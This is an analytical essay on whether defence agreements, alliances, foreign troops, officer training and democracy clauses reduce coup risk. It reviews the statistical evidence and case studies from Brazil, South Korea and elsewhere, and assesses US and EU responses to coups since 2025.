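Rahman's *Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* tests these agreements in three ways. For each country and year, Rahman recorded whether anyone attempted a coup and whether at least one agreement was in force. After he allowed for income, democracy, past coups, alliances and military strength, countries with an agreement had less than half the odds of a coup attempt of countries without one.

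The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. At a risk of 4 per cent a year, roughly the world average, the odds of a coup attempt are 0.04/0.96, or 0.042. Halving them gives 0.021, which is a risk of about 2 per cent. Halving the odds of a rare event therefore nearly halves its probability. The effect is smaller for common events. An event with a 50 per cent chance has odds of 1, and halving those reduces the chance only to 33 per cent.

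An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Researchers usually estimate it with logistic regression, a method for outcomes that either happen or don't. In its simplest form the model is

ln(r/(1 − r)) = a + bT

where r is the risk of an attempt in a given year, and T is 1 for a country with the tie and 0 for a country without it. Having the tie multiplies the odds by e^b, so a b of −0.7 gives an odds ratio of about 0.5. Income and the other variables enter as further terms of the same kind. Rahman also gave each country its own baseline, a, because some countries are riskier than others for reasons that no variable captures.

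More agreements were associated with a lower coup risk, but the reduction shrank with each additional agreement, and after eight to ten it was no longer statistically significant.

There may be a selection effect, since governments with loyal armies may find it easier to sign agreements. Rahman replies that all sorts of countries signed. By 2010 about 60 autocracies and 80 democracies had at least one agreement, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Egypt, whose armies had repeatedly intervened in politics. This variety weakens the objection, but a coup-prone country may still wait for a calm period before signing. Rahman cites Greece as one example of an agreement helping civilians control the army, but its agreements date from the late 1980s, more than ten years after the last known Greek plot, so they can hardly have ended the plotting.

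Rahman's second test uses an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a country more likely to have the tie but affects coups in no other way. He used the number of agreements that a country's neighbours had signed a year earlier, giving nearer neighbours more weight. Governments copy their neighbours, and a neighbour presumably doesn't sign a treaty because a coup is likely in the country next door.

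To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that 60 per cent of countries have an agreement where their neighbours have signed many, and 40 per cent where their neighbours have signed few. The yearly risk of a coup attempt is 3.6 per cent in the first group and 4.0 per cent in the second. The neighbours' example has then led an extra 20 per cent of countries to sign and reduced the average risk by 0.4 percentage points. If it reduced the risk only by leading them to sign, each agreement must reduce the yearly risk by 0.4/0.2, or 2 percentage points.

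The estimate of 2 points depends on that "only". Neighbours may sign more agreements in regions that are becoming more peaceful, or where coups are becoming less accepted. If these regional trends directly lowered the risk by 0.1 points, the agreements would account for 0.3 points of the reduction rather than 0.4, and each would lower the risk by 1.5 points instead of 2. Rahman controls for alliances and foreign threats, which deals with some of the problem. No statistical test can rule out the rest, because the assumption is about influences that the researcher has not measured.

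Rahman's third test, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. If the risk falls from 5 to 2 per cent among countries that sign and from 6 to 4 per cent among those that have not signed yet, the estimated effect of the agreements is the extra fall of one percentage point. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Rahman checked this over the 30 years before signing and found no meaningful difference. But his data cover only 31 years, so the earliest part of that comparison can include only countries that signed at the very end of the period. About 140 countries had signed by 2010, so few were left for comparison.

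The three tests have different weaknesses but find an effect in the same direction, which is decent evidence that the agreements reduced coup risk in the average country. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### Defence pacts

Formal alliances did not have the same effect in Rahman's data. Depending on the model, countries in a defence pact were either about as likely as other countries to have a coup attempt or more likely. Rahman takes this as evidence that plotters do not mainly fear angering a foreign patron, because if they did, treaty allies should be the best protected.

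This result does not settle whether NATO prevented coups, because the variable records only whether a country belongs to any defence pact. Most of Latin America has belonged to one with the United States since the late 1940s, so Bolivia, which has had many coups, counts as an ally in the same way as Belgium. An average over such different alliances could hide a protective effect in one of them.

A doctoral dissertation completed in February 2026 finds that defence pacts deter civil wars but raise the risk of coups. Rebels have to face both the army and its foreign ally. Within the government, however, it may be unclear whom the ally supports, which can embolden both the leader and his rivals. Non-aggression and neutrality pacts, which promise no military help, had no systematic effect on coups or civil wars, so the effect seems to depend on what a treaty promises.

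Allied countries may have a higher coup risk partly because leaders who already fear a coup are the most eager to sign pacts. This would raise the coup rate among allied countries even if the pacts had no effect.

The political scientist Andrew Boutton, whose 2019 article Rahman cites, argues that the prospect of foreign rescue lets dictators with a guarantee take measures against their own armies, such as purges and rival security forces, often with more violence as a result. These measures, known as coup-proofing, make a coup harder to carry out but give officers more reason to want one, so the number of attempts could rise or fall. Boutton's argument is about authoritarian governments, and a democratic leader with an American guarantee, such as a Danish prime minister, has no comparable reason to purge the officer corps.

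### American troops

Allen and colleagues analysed coups from 1951 to 2019 and found that the presence of American troops made them less likely. This need not conflict with the results for defence pacts, because a pact is only a promise and many countries with one host no American soldiers.

The effect of American troops on coups is hard to measure because the United States chose where to station them. Its largest long-term deployments have been in Germany and Japan, which soon became rich and had few people likely to attempt a coup. A regression can control for income, but it cannot easily control for how confident American planners were that a host government would last. The United States may also withdraw troops from a country that is becoming unstable. A coup there would then count as one in a country without American troops, which would make the deployments look more protective than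 they were.

South Korea and Turkey had coups while American troops were stationed there, so troops do not always prevent coups. Both cases are still consistent with a finding that troops reduce coups on average, since each country might have had more coups without them.

### Training officers

American military training is associated with more coup attempts. In War on the Rocks, Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley compared countries that did and did not send officers to the International Military Education and Training programme, which the US government funds. In the year after receiving any training, 5.3 per cent of countries had a coup attempt backed by their own military, compared with 2.7 per cent of countries that had received none. The odds were 0.056 and 0.028, a ratio of 2.

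The raw comparison is biased against the programme because the untrained group includes Japan, Australia and many Western European countries, which are not eligible and would have had very few coups anyway. But Savage and Caverley found a similar doubling after allowing for income, growth, democracy, the time since the last coup and many other differences. The result also held when they matched each case of training with the most similar case without it.

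They argue that the way countries are selected for training should make the programme look safer than it is. The best predictor of a coup is a recent one, and the United States usually cuts training after a coup, which removes some of the riskiest countries from the trained group. This is a good reply, but it covers only visible risks. If American officials give more training to countries whose armies privately worry them, training will still appear to cause coups that were already likely.

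Two further results support the idea that training makes officers more capable of a coup. Other American military aid had no significant effect, perhaps because governments can spend the money they save on protecting themselves. Training also was not associated with more coups by people without military backing, though it might have been if the countries receiving it were simply unstable.

Ruby and Gibler (2010) had earlier linked American war colleges to fewer coups. According to Savage and Caverley, most of the officers in that study attended at their own governments' expense. A government that pays to send its colonels abroad for a year probably trusts them, so the two studies may have covered different sorts of army. Rahman also cites a 2022 study by McLauchlin, Seymour and Martel that used more detailed data and found the harmful effect in only one small American programme. It would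 therefore be rash to conclude that all foreign training doubles the risk.

### Dictators and their patrons

In *The Durability of Client Regimes*, Casey (2020) used data on all autocratic client regimes between 1946 and 2010 to examine whether foreign patrons kept dictators in power. Clients of the United States, France or Britain survived no better than other dictatorships, while Soviet clients were less likely to collapse.

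Casey attributes the difference to coups. The Soviet Union made its clients adopt effective methods of preventing coups, and the Western powers did not. In Eastern Europe, for example, the armed forces contained party cells and political officers, so a colonel who sounded out his colleagues about a coup could not be sure who was listening. The United States sent money and weapons without this kind of supervision.

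These results may understate Western protection because of how patrons selected their clients. If the United States tended to rescue dictators who were already in trouble, its clients would have fallen sooner than others without its help. They lasted about as long, so American help might have made up the difference. The results may overstate Soviet protection, because Moscow may have preferred clients with disciplined parties that could control an army on their own.

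Casey found that a powerful patron's support did little for a regime unless the patron also changed how the army worked. This is relevant to democracies because NATO also intervened in how militaries were run, though far more mildly, by demanding civilian control.

*Covert Action, Hidden Influence* (2011) suggests that a country's attitude to Washington also matters. It covers 1946 to 2002 and measures military contact by how long a country had received American arms. The length of this contact was significantly related to both coup attempts and successful coups in countries with an anti-American alignment, but not in pro-American ones. This fits the paper's argument, drawn from Iran, Guatemala and Chile, that the United States used military contacts as one way to encourage coups against governments it disliked.

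The contrast is less certain than it sounds. An effect can be significant in one group and insignificant in another merely because the second group has fewer coups or noisier data. To show that the effects differ, researchers have to test the difference directly.

### Treaties that punish coups

Foreign pressure had more effect after the Cold War, at least once a coup had succeeded. In *Coups and Democracy*, Marinov and Goemans (2014) found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. The countries most dependent on Western aid changed first. Marinov and Goemans think Western pressure also helps explain why coups became less common. That is plausible, but the Soviet collapse changed so much at once that the timing alone can't show how much of the decline was due to Western pressure.

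Regional organisations have tried to make such pressure automatic. Wobig (2013), in *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, studied treaties with democracy clauses. The dissertation's opening, reposted as *Coup D' tat Prevention* (2017), defines these clauses as provisions that penalise the overthrow of democracy, including by possible suspension from the organisation. Eight organisations had adopted such a clause. Between 1991 and 2008, countries bound by one were less likely to have a coup attempt, and any attempts were less likely to succeed.

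Wobig cautions that the evidence for this result varies widely from case to case. The organisations did enforce their rules. After every successful coup in a member state since 2000, they either suspended the country or refrained only after its new rulers had promised early elections. But organisations may also adopt a clause because most of their members are already committed to democracy, in which case those members would have been at lower risk of coups even before the clause.

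Coup plotters can outlast international penalties, as they did in Honduras. In June 2009, soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica. The Organization of American States (OAS) suspended the country, no government recognised the new leadership, and sanctions may have cost as much as 2 billion dollars. The new leaders still held on until the elections that November, and Zelaya was not reinstated. Over the next two years, most foreign governments came to accept the winner of those elections.

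Supporters of democracy clauses prefer to cite Paraguay. On 22 April 1996 President Carlos Wasmosy ordered the army commander, General Lino Oviedo, to leave his post, and Oviedo refused. *Did Regional Integration Save Democracy in Paraguay?* (Stromberg 1997) describes this confrontation as the climax of a growing power struggle. Oviedo had been gaining influence since the 1989 coup that ended Alfredo Stroessner's dictatorship, and he now demanded that Wasmosy resign. The United States, the OAS and Paraguay's partners in the trade bloc Mercosur, above all Brazil and Argentina, backed Wasmosy, and Oviedo gave up his command within days. The *Economist*, which Wobig quotes, wrote that without Mercosur the country would almost certainly have returned to military rule.

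Perhaps it would have, but Mercosur had no binding democracy clause at the time. Its members signed one in 1998, partly because of what had happened in Paraguay. The case is therefore better evidence that large neighbours have influence than that treaties deter coups. Oviedo also faced opposition at home, from street protesters and from a navy and air force that stayed loyal to the president. The clause did not deter soldiers sympathetic to Oviedo from attempting another coup in May 2000, which also failed.

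### Why the findings differ

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of ties. Defence cooperation agreements usually combine training with equipment and joint exercises that the army could lose after a coup, while Savage and Caverley studied training alone. An agreement may well discourage coups overall even if the training encourages them.

Differences in period explain little of this disagreement. Savage and Caverley found the effect of training both during and after the Cold War, and their data overlap with Rahman's for 30 years. Period matters more when comparing Casey with Wobig. Most of the years Casey studied fall in the Cold War, when Western governments often tolerated coups by friendly officers, and all of Wobig's come after it.

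The studies also cover different kinds of regimes. Casey looked only at dictatorships, where a coup may replace one dictator with another and a patron may not care which one rules. Democracy clauses protect elected governments, at least in principle, so a patron that ignores coups against dictators might still punish coups against elected governments.

Finally, the studies count different things. Suppose that a country without foreign training has four coup attempts in a century and two succeed. With training, it has three attempts, but two still succeed because its officers are more skilful. Training would appear to protect the government in a study of attempts but to have no effect in a study of successful coups. A study of regime survival, like Casey's, would also include revolutions and invasions, which an ally might prevent without affecting the army's loyalty.

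Researchers have no standard list of other causes of coups to control for, so two people with the same data can reasonably choose different lists and get different answers. They may also be tempted to keep the list that supports their theory. Results that hold up across many versions of the model, as Rahman's and Savage and Caverley's do, therefore deserve more weight.

### What this means for rich democracies

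None of these studies provides much evidence about Denmark or Canada. The basic logistic model uses the same value of b for every country, so it assumes that if an agreement halves the odds of a coup in Mali, it also halves them in Denmark. Checking that assumption would require a fair number of coup attempts in rich democracies, some with the tie and some without, but there have been hardly any in either group.

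One common version of the model lets each country's baseline take whatever value fits best. Countries without coups then drop out of the analysis, because a low enough baseline fits a record like Denmark's perfectly, whatever its alliances. Rahman's version keeps these countries by assuming that the baselines follow a bell curve, but nearly all the information about b still comes from countries where coups happen.

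Rahman found similar results with and without the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. This means little, because OECD members had so few coup attempts that leaving them out would barely change the estimate, whether or not the agreements worked there. Their best-known attempts in those years were Turkey's in 1980 and Spain's in 1981. Rahman also found no significant difference between democracies and other regimes, but most coups against democracies happen in poor ones, so this too is mainly evidence about countries like Niger or Honduras.

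If a tie cut the yearly risk of a coup attempt in a rich democracy from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, a researcher would need roughly 49,000 country-years with the tie and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance. Those samples would contain about 49 attempts in the unprotected group and 24 or 25 in the protected one. Forty rich democracies, half of them protected, would take almost 2,500 years to provide that much data. If the tie cut the risk from 4 to 2 per cent, about 1,200 country-years in each group would be enough, which is why researchers can find effects in the world as a whole.

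Even if the rich democracies had more coups, it would be hard to tell which outside tie had made the difference, because these countries have so many at once. A typical one belongs to NATO and the EU, has several defence cooperation agreements and trades heavily with the United States.

Holding income constant can also hide part of NATO's effect. If NATO helped Western Europe become prosperous, as Person and McFaul argue, a regression that compares only equally rich countries leaves out any protection from coups that came through that prosperity. But if these countries would have grown rich anyway, leaving income out would attribute to NATO protection that came from wealth. Data on coups can't settle this, because the answer depends on what caused the economic growth.

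My best reading of the mechanisms is that most of these effects would be weaker in a rich democracy.

Defence cooperation agreements reassure officers who doubt that their government will keep paying for the army. Dutch officers have little reason to doubt this, because parliament votes the defence budget every year and the state pays its bills. Foreign training should also be less dangerous in the Netherlands, because a Dutch colonel who comes home with new skills still has few colleagues who would follow him in a coup. The findings apply better to NATO's poorer Cold War members, whose armies resembled those in the data.

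### A better test

A more suitable model would assume that some democracies are practically immune to coups. *How IOs Support Democratization* (Poast 2017) uses a model of this kind, called a split-population model, to study international organisations. The model treats some democracies as consolidated and others as still at risk. Nobody can directly observe which group a country is in, so the model estimates the probability from the country's characteristics and record. A further equation accounts for some democracies seeking membership more readily than others. Poast finds that membership makes consolidation more likely.

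This comes closer to the usual claim that NATO and the EU helped countries get out of danger for good. But a democracy that has survived for 40 years may be consolidated or merely lucky, and the model can only estimate which is more likely. Poast also measures the survival of democracy in general, so the analysis would have to be repeated for coups, with alliances, troops, training and agreements all in the same model and over the same years.

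Accidents of timing would help researchers deal with selection. In 2008 NATO invited Albania and Croatia to join but not Macedonia, because Greece objected to Macedonia's name. The dispute had nothing to do with the loyalty of the Macedonian army, so the delay, which lasted until 2020, was close to a natural experiment. None of the three countries had a coup attempt in those years. One such comparison proves very little, but researchers could collect others, including entries delayed by a veto, a referendum or a change of government in an existing member.

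Studying events that are more common than coups would also help. Researchers could start with the Cline Center's list of conspiracies. Officers' public threats, refusals to obey ministers and disputes over promotions would provide many more cases, even in countries where no one has tried to seize power.

Researchers could also run a survey experiment with officers. Some would read about a political crisis in which the allies had promised to suspend any country that had a coup, and others would read the same story without the promise. Each would then estimate how many colleagues would support a takeover. Officers might not answer honestly, and an imaginary crisis is a poor substitute for a real one. But the difference between the two groups would be direct evidence on whether soldiers in a rich democracy take allied threats into account.

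## Would the United States and Europe still act against a coup in an allied democracy?

In 2022 American officials warned Brazil's officers not to help a defeated president stay in power, but in 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on the judge overseeing his prosecution. The United States had much the same influence over Brazil in both years but a different president. Washington can still punish officers in an allied country for a coup, though they have less reason than in the 1990s to assume that it will.

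### The warnings to Brazil's officers

Brazil is outside NATO but belongs to Latin America's defence pact with the United States. In 2019 Washington named it a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes it easier to buy American arms and train with American forces. Its president at the time was Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who claimed for years, without evidence, that the country's voting machines were open to fraud.

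American pressure began well before the election of October 2022. In July 2021, CIA director William Burns told senior Brazilian officials that Bolsonaro should stop casting doubt on the voting system, according to a Reuters account cited by The Brazilian Report. *How U.S. Pressure Helped Save Brazil's Democracy* (Stuenkel 2024) argues that the Biden administration kept generals who supported Bolsonaro from carrying out a coup. US senators publicly warned against ignoring the result, and Americans privately told the armed forces that a break with democracy would leave Brazil isolated.

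The Americans also had good sources. According to Stuenkel, Bolsonaro's vice-president, the retired general Hamilton Mourão, told a former US ambassador over lunch in New York in 2022 that he was worried about antidemocratic currents in the armed forces. American officials warned the Brazilian armed forces, whose help a president would need to stay in power illegally. In Greece in 1967, they had warned the king while the colonels made their own plans.

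Bolsonaro lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. Court documents suggest that he then edited a decree that would have overturned the result and imprisoned a Supreme Court justice, and that a loyal general agreed to supply troops. He showed his plans to the heads of the armed forces. Lawfare reports that the commanders of the army and air force refused to cooperate and later testified to this. The navy's commander was willing to go along.

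The scheme of late 2022 was an attempted executive coup. Lula took office on 1 January 2023, and a week later Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, apparently hoping the army would step in. It did not, and the police cleared the buildings the same day.

### How much the warnings mattered

Prosecutors said the plot failed only because it lacked military support, according to AFP's *Brazil's Bolsonaro given 27-year term for coup plotting* (2025). American pressure was therefore decisive only if it changed the commanders' minds. Stuenkel thinks the pressure was "likely decisive", which implies that it probably did change their minds.

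Suppose the commanders had a 90 per cent chance of refusing after hearing the warnings and a 70 per cent chance of refusing without them. If the warnings never backfired, they made the difference in 20 of every 90 refusals, or 22 per cent. They were more likely than not to have been decisive only if the chance of refusal without them was below 45 per cent.

It was probably higher than that. Leading politicians, including the speaker of the lower house, had accepted the result on election night, and the army's commander saw no lawful basis for the decree. The head of the navy presumably knew of the American warnings too, and they did not stop him. But tens of thousands of people were camping outside military bases to demand intervention, and at least one general was ready to provide troops. The army's commander might well have wavered if Washington had seemed indifferent.

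The plotters also had reason to think American hostility would not last. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that Bolsonaro's son Eduardo visited Donald Trump in Florida after his father's defeat and spoke to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. An officer who expected Trump to return to office in 2025 could have discounted Biden's threats.

Much of what is known about the campaign comes from Americans who took part in it and had an interest in making it look effective. *The not-so-discreet US campaign to pressure Brazil's foreign policy* (Marin 2023), published in the left-wing outlet Peoples Dispatch, argues that the press coverage itself served American interests. These interests are a reason to treat the accounts with care, but officials with selfish motives can still give effective warnings. Brookings' *Autonomy or alignment* argues, in more measured terms, that change in a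 democracy must come overwhelmingly from within, and that American support helped Brazil's institutions. The warnings probably made it easier for the two commanders to refuse and may have discouraged less senior officers from joining.

The European Union did less. Stuenkel (2025), in *Brazil's Presidential Transition*, calls its response cautious and says it shows the limits of the Union's ability to act decisively.

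### Washington turns against the prosecution

On 11 September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and seven of his closest allies, including senior officers, and sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison. International IDEA's *Former President Jair Bolsonaro and allies are convicted for coup attempt* (2025) notes that Brazil had never before convicted a leader for attempting a coup, despite its long history of coups.

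The US government had tried to prevent this verdict. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the trial, which he called a witch hunt. The same month his government imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the justice in charge of the case, under a law meant to punish human rights abusers and corrupt officials. The government accused him of censoring political speech on social media. Moraes said he was removing false reports that undermined trust in Brazil's democracy.

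Stargardter (2026) interviewed ten current and former American officials for the Reuters report *Inside the Trump-administration campaign to return Brazil’s Bolsonaro clan to power*. They said two political appointees at the State Department, Darren Beattie and Ricardo Pita, pushed for the sanctions to help the Bolsonaros. Three of the officials said the two men told American diplomats in Brazil that restoring Bolsonaro was US policy. After Bolsonaro's conviction, Beattie and Pita backed another of his sons, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, and told embassy staff to avoid Flávio's conservative rivals.

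Reuters could not determine to what extent the two men were following orders from the White House or the secretary of state. The State Department replied that its actions were meant to protect free speech and fight drug traffickers. But Trump had publicly linked the tariff to the trial, so at least part of the pressure was presidential policy.

In November 2025 Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the tariff on Brazil, and in December his government lifted the sanctions on Moraes. The United States announced new tariffs in July 2026, which Brazil's government called unfair and offensive, according to AP's *Brazil threatens reciprocal tariffs after US targets imports* (2026). By October, duties of 25 and 37.5 per cent covered 10.8 billion dollars of Brazilian exports (Silva, *Brazil Awaits US Tariff Offer After Lula Win*, 2026). These later tariffs are weaker evidence of political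 motives, since the two governments also had ordinary trade disputes.

Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro on 25 October 2026 by more than four million votes. The next day Trump said, without offering evidence, that it "looked like another rigged election". He objected to the Brazilian Supreme Court's decision to extend voting by two hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump says Lula's win rigged while opposition recognizes win* cites an analysis that found fewer than 35,000 votes, about 0.03 per cent of the total, came in during the extra time. Bolsonaro sought to annul the result, but his own party accepted it. On 4 December Trump again called the election unfair but said he liked Lula (Fonseca 2026, *Trump Likes Lula but Not Brazil’s Election*).

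Brazil's democracy survived one disputed election with American support and another in which the American president cast doubt on the winner. This suggests that it no longer depended on American support, if it ever had. But the second election was an easier test, because Flávio Bolsonaro was a senator who commanded no troops, and any officer thinking of helping him knew that generals had gone to prison for helping his father.

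That penalty may now shrink. In May 2026 Brazil's Congress changed how courts calculate sentences for coup offences, and on 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold the law. Bolsonaro is serving his sentence under house arrest. The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much of it he will be spared. Lighter sentences give future plotters less to fear from failure, whatever foreign governments do.

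### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea is a harder case for the claim that an American alliance prevents coups in rich democracies. Its income per head is close to Japan's, it has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1953, and it hosts about 28,500 American troops. Yet on the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament.

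Yoon had quarrelled for months with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. He declared martial law on television shortly before half past ten, accusing his opponents of sympathy with North Korea. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. This was another attempted executive coup. The constitution allows martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency, and South Korea faced neither. It also does not allow the president to close the Assembly, whose power to lift martial law is the main check on him.

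American officials said that Yoon's government had given them no notice before he declared martial law, and South Korea's foreign minister later admitted that he had not taken a call from the US ambassador that night. At first, the White House said only that it was in contact with Seoul and was watching closely.

The Koreans moved faster. Opposition leaders called people to the Assembly, and thousands came. Members climbed the fence to get past the police, while their staff blocked corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at the special forces. At about one in the morning, all 190 members in the chamber voted to lift martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and at about half past four Yoon announced that he would comply.

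Many of the soldiers had been half-hearted. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out of the chamber, but his men did not do it. A colonel from the capital's defence command told reinforcements to wait on the far side of the river. Armed troops could have stopped the unarmed members from voting, so the vote took place only because officers chose not to use force.

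The Americans spoke more firmly once the danger had passed. Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said the next day that Yoon had "badly misjudged" the situation. The Pentagon postponed talks with Seoul on nuclear planning, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin left South Korea out of a trip to Asia. These steps were mild, but there was little left to punish because the democratic institutions had already won.

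Washington had no chance to warn Yoon in advance, as it had warned Chun in 1987. It also had less direct influence over the Korean army than in 1961, because it had given up peacetime operational command of Korean forces in 1994. An American threat could deter Yoon in 2024 only if he believed in it before he acted. Either he did not, or he thought the United States would forgive a strongly pro-American president.

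The alliance may still have influenced the officers who refused to use force, if they considered what would happen to a Korean army cut off from its main partner. But those who testified spoke mostly of the law and their unwillingness to harm civilians, and older Koreans remembered the killings in Gwangju in 1980. The won also fell to its lowest level in two years that night. If Yoon had kept martial law in place for weeks, foreign investors and governments would have mattered far more than they did in six hours.

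Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. In February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Trump's reaction was much milder than it had been to Bolsonaro's trial. Hours before he met Yoon's elected successor in August 2025, he wrote on social media that events in South Korea looked like a "Purge or Revolution", but when they met he dismissed this as a misunderstanding. South Korea was a more valuable ally than Brazil, and Yoon's family did not lobby in Washington on the scale that the Bolsonaros did.

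### American policy since 2025

American officials can now do less on their own initiative to defend an elected government. In July 2025 the State Department instructed embassies not to comment on the fairness of foreign elections, or on a country's democratic values, unless the United States had a clear and compelling interest in doing so. It told them that they should normally only congratulate the winner.

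The instruction allows exceptions, and a coup in a NATO country would surely be one. But embassies would need time to get permission, and on Singh's account of coups, an ambassador's statement matters most in the first hours. The instruction also does not bind the president, who has commented on Brazil's election in a way that embassies may not.

The administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 rejects imposing democratic change on countries with different traditions. But it accuses European governments of suppressing free speech and political opposition, and speaks of encouraging resistance within European countries to their present course. It also welcomes the growing influence of nationalist parties there.

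The strategy does not endorse coups, and most of the European parties it favours compete in elections. Criticising an ally's limits on speech is also arguably a defence of democracy. But plotters would care most about how Washington judges the particular government they want to remove. If American leaders already regard a European cabinet as undemocratic, officers who remove it can claim to be restoring freedom, much as officers in the Cold War claimed to be stopping communism.

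The administration also dismantled most of the US system for supporting democracy abroad. It cancelled more than four-fifths of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development in early 2025 and closed the agency that July. It tried to end funding for the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress had financed since 1983 to support parties, unions and independent media overseas.

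These cuts hardly affect Denmark or Japan directly, because rich democracies received almost none of this money. They matter more in poorer countries, where a court or an election commission may depend on foreign support. They also leave the United States with fewer people who know local politicians and officers. Such contacts helped the Biden administration direct its warnings in Brazil.

The United States has the strength to intervene abroad and is not generally reluctant to do so. American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. They left his vice-president in charge at first, although independent tallies showed that the opposition had won the 2024 election.

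### Greenland and the state of NATO

In January 2026 the United States threatened Denmark, a NATO ally. Trump wanted Denmark to give up Greenland, a self-governing territory of the Danish kingdom, and said he would put tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. On 21 January he ruled out using force and dropped the tariff threat. The United States, Denmark and Greenland later reached an agreement. Marc Pierini writes in a Carnegie Endowment commentary that the agreement acknowledged Danish and Greenlandic sovereignty but will help Washington dominate the island politically and economically.

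The dispute was about territory, and there is no sign that any Danish officer saw it as an opportunity for a coup. But it weakens the idea that plotters in a NATO country would automatically face a united alliance. Plotters would know that a European government in a quarrel with Washington could not be sure of quick American support.

The American commitment to NATO is formally intact. A member must give a year's notice before leaving, and a 2023 US law bars the president from withdrawing without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. At the Hague summit in June 2025, the allies reaffirmed Article 5 and agreed to raise spending on defence and related security to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. Congress's defence law for 2026 also makes it harder for the Pentagon to cut its forces in Europe below 76,000 troops.

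But a US president could keep all these commitments and still accept a coup government in an allied country, as earlier presidents did in Greece and Turkey.

### What the European Union could do

The European Union could do the most harm to a junta in one of its own member states. It can withhold funds, as it did from Hungary, and suspend the country's voting rights. If the country uses the euro, the European Central Bank could act even faster by restricting emergency credit to its banks, which the bank's governing council can do by a two-thirds majority. When the central bank stopped increasing this credit to Greek banks in June 2015, during Greece's debt crisis, the government had to close them for three weeks and limit cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day.

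A junta in Athens or Lisbon could therefore run short of cash within days. The central bank has no mandate to defend democracy, so it would have to justify a cut in funding on financial grounds, for example that the banks were no longer sound. That would not be hard after a coup, because depositors would already be moving their money abroad and investors would be selling the country's bonds.

The EU can cut support to a country outside its borders within days of a coup, but its member governments can take weeks or months to agree on sanctions. Soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president on 26 July 2023, and three days later the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, announced an end to budget support and security cooperation. The member governments did not agree on a legal framework for sanctions until 23 October. After the coup in Myanmar in February 2021, they took seven weeks to impose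 sanctions on the coup's leaders.

EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 governments. If each had a 2 per cent chance of objecting, and they decided independently, the chance of agreement would be 0.98^27, or 58 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it would be 25 per cent. But in practice governments press one another, trade favours and usually give way when they are alone, so the true odds are better. Still, a junta needs only one government to object, and it can look for the one that most wants its gas, its investment or its help with migration.

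Such interests led European governments to work with the president of Tunisia, a country close to Italy, after he carried out an executive coup. Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, with soldiers at its gates, and then ruled by decree. Two years later the EU signed a partnership with him that included 105 million euros to control migration.

The United States and Europe would have more at stake in a rich neighbour. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain, for example, makes respect for democracy an essential element and allows either side to suspend the agreement after a serious breach. Few British officers are likely to have read it, but they would probably still know that a coup could threaten trade, because it is widely known in Britain how much of the country's trade is with Europe.

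### The norm against coups

After the Cold War, governments began to treat coups as illegitimate whichever side carried them out. In June 1991 the Organization of American States agreed that its members' foreign ministers would meet within ten days of any interruption of democracy. In July 2000 African governments adopted the Lomé Declaration, which called for suspending a coup government at once and giving it up to six months to restore constitutional rule. The African Union (AU) later barred the perpetrators of a coup from standing in the elections held to restore constitutional rule.

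The early results were encouraging. In May 1993 President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala dissolved congress and the courts. The United States threatened to withdraw trade privileges, Guatemalan exporters panicked, and the army abandoned him within about a week. Foreign pressure succeeded because it gave powerful Guatemalans a reason to oppose him.

The United States and Europe never acted against every coup. After the Egyptian army removed the elected president in 2013, the Obama administration declined to determine whether this was a coup, and so avoided the law that would have cut off aid. Such exceptions then became more common. Between August 2020 and November 2025, soldiers carried out 10 successful coups in Africa, or 11 counting the military council's takeover of Chad after its president died in battle.

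| Coup or attempt | Response from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chad, April 2021 | The AU did not suspend the country | The council's leader won the presidential election of 2024 |
| Niger, July 2023 | Sanctions, aid cuts and a threat of invasion by neighbours | The junta stayed in power |
| Gabon, August 2023 | AU suspension | The coup leader won the election of April 2025, and the AU readmitted the country |
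| Madagascar, October 2025 | AU suspension | The colonel who led the coup became president |
| Benin, December 2025 | Nigerian air strikes, West African troops and French support | The attempt failed the same day |

The case that the norm has faded rests mainly on Niger and Gabon. The West African bloc ECOWAS gave Niger's officers a week to restore the president or face possible military action. It let the deadline pass and lifted most of its sanctions in February 2024. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, all under military rule, left the bloc in January 2025. An empty threat does more damage than silence because the next group of plotters will remember it. In Gabon, the African Union let the coup leader legitimize his rule by winning an election that the union's own rules barred him from entering.

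But coup leaders still behave as if recognition matters to them. Gabon's general held an election within 20 months of his coup, and even a flawed election carries some risk. The African Union still suspends most countries after a coup, and suspension makes it harder to borrow or attract investors. These penalties may nonetheless be too small to deter an officer who expects to take control of a country.

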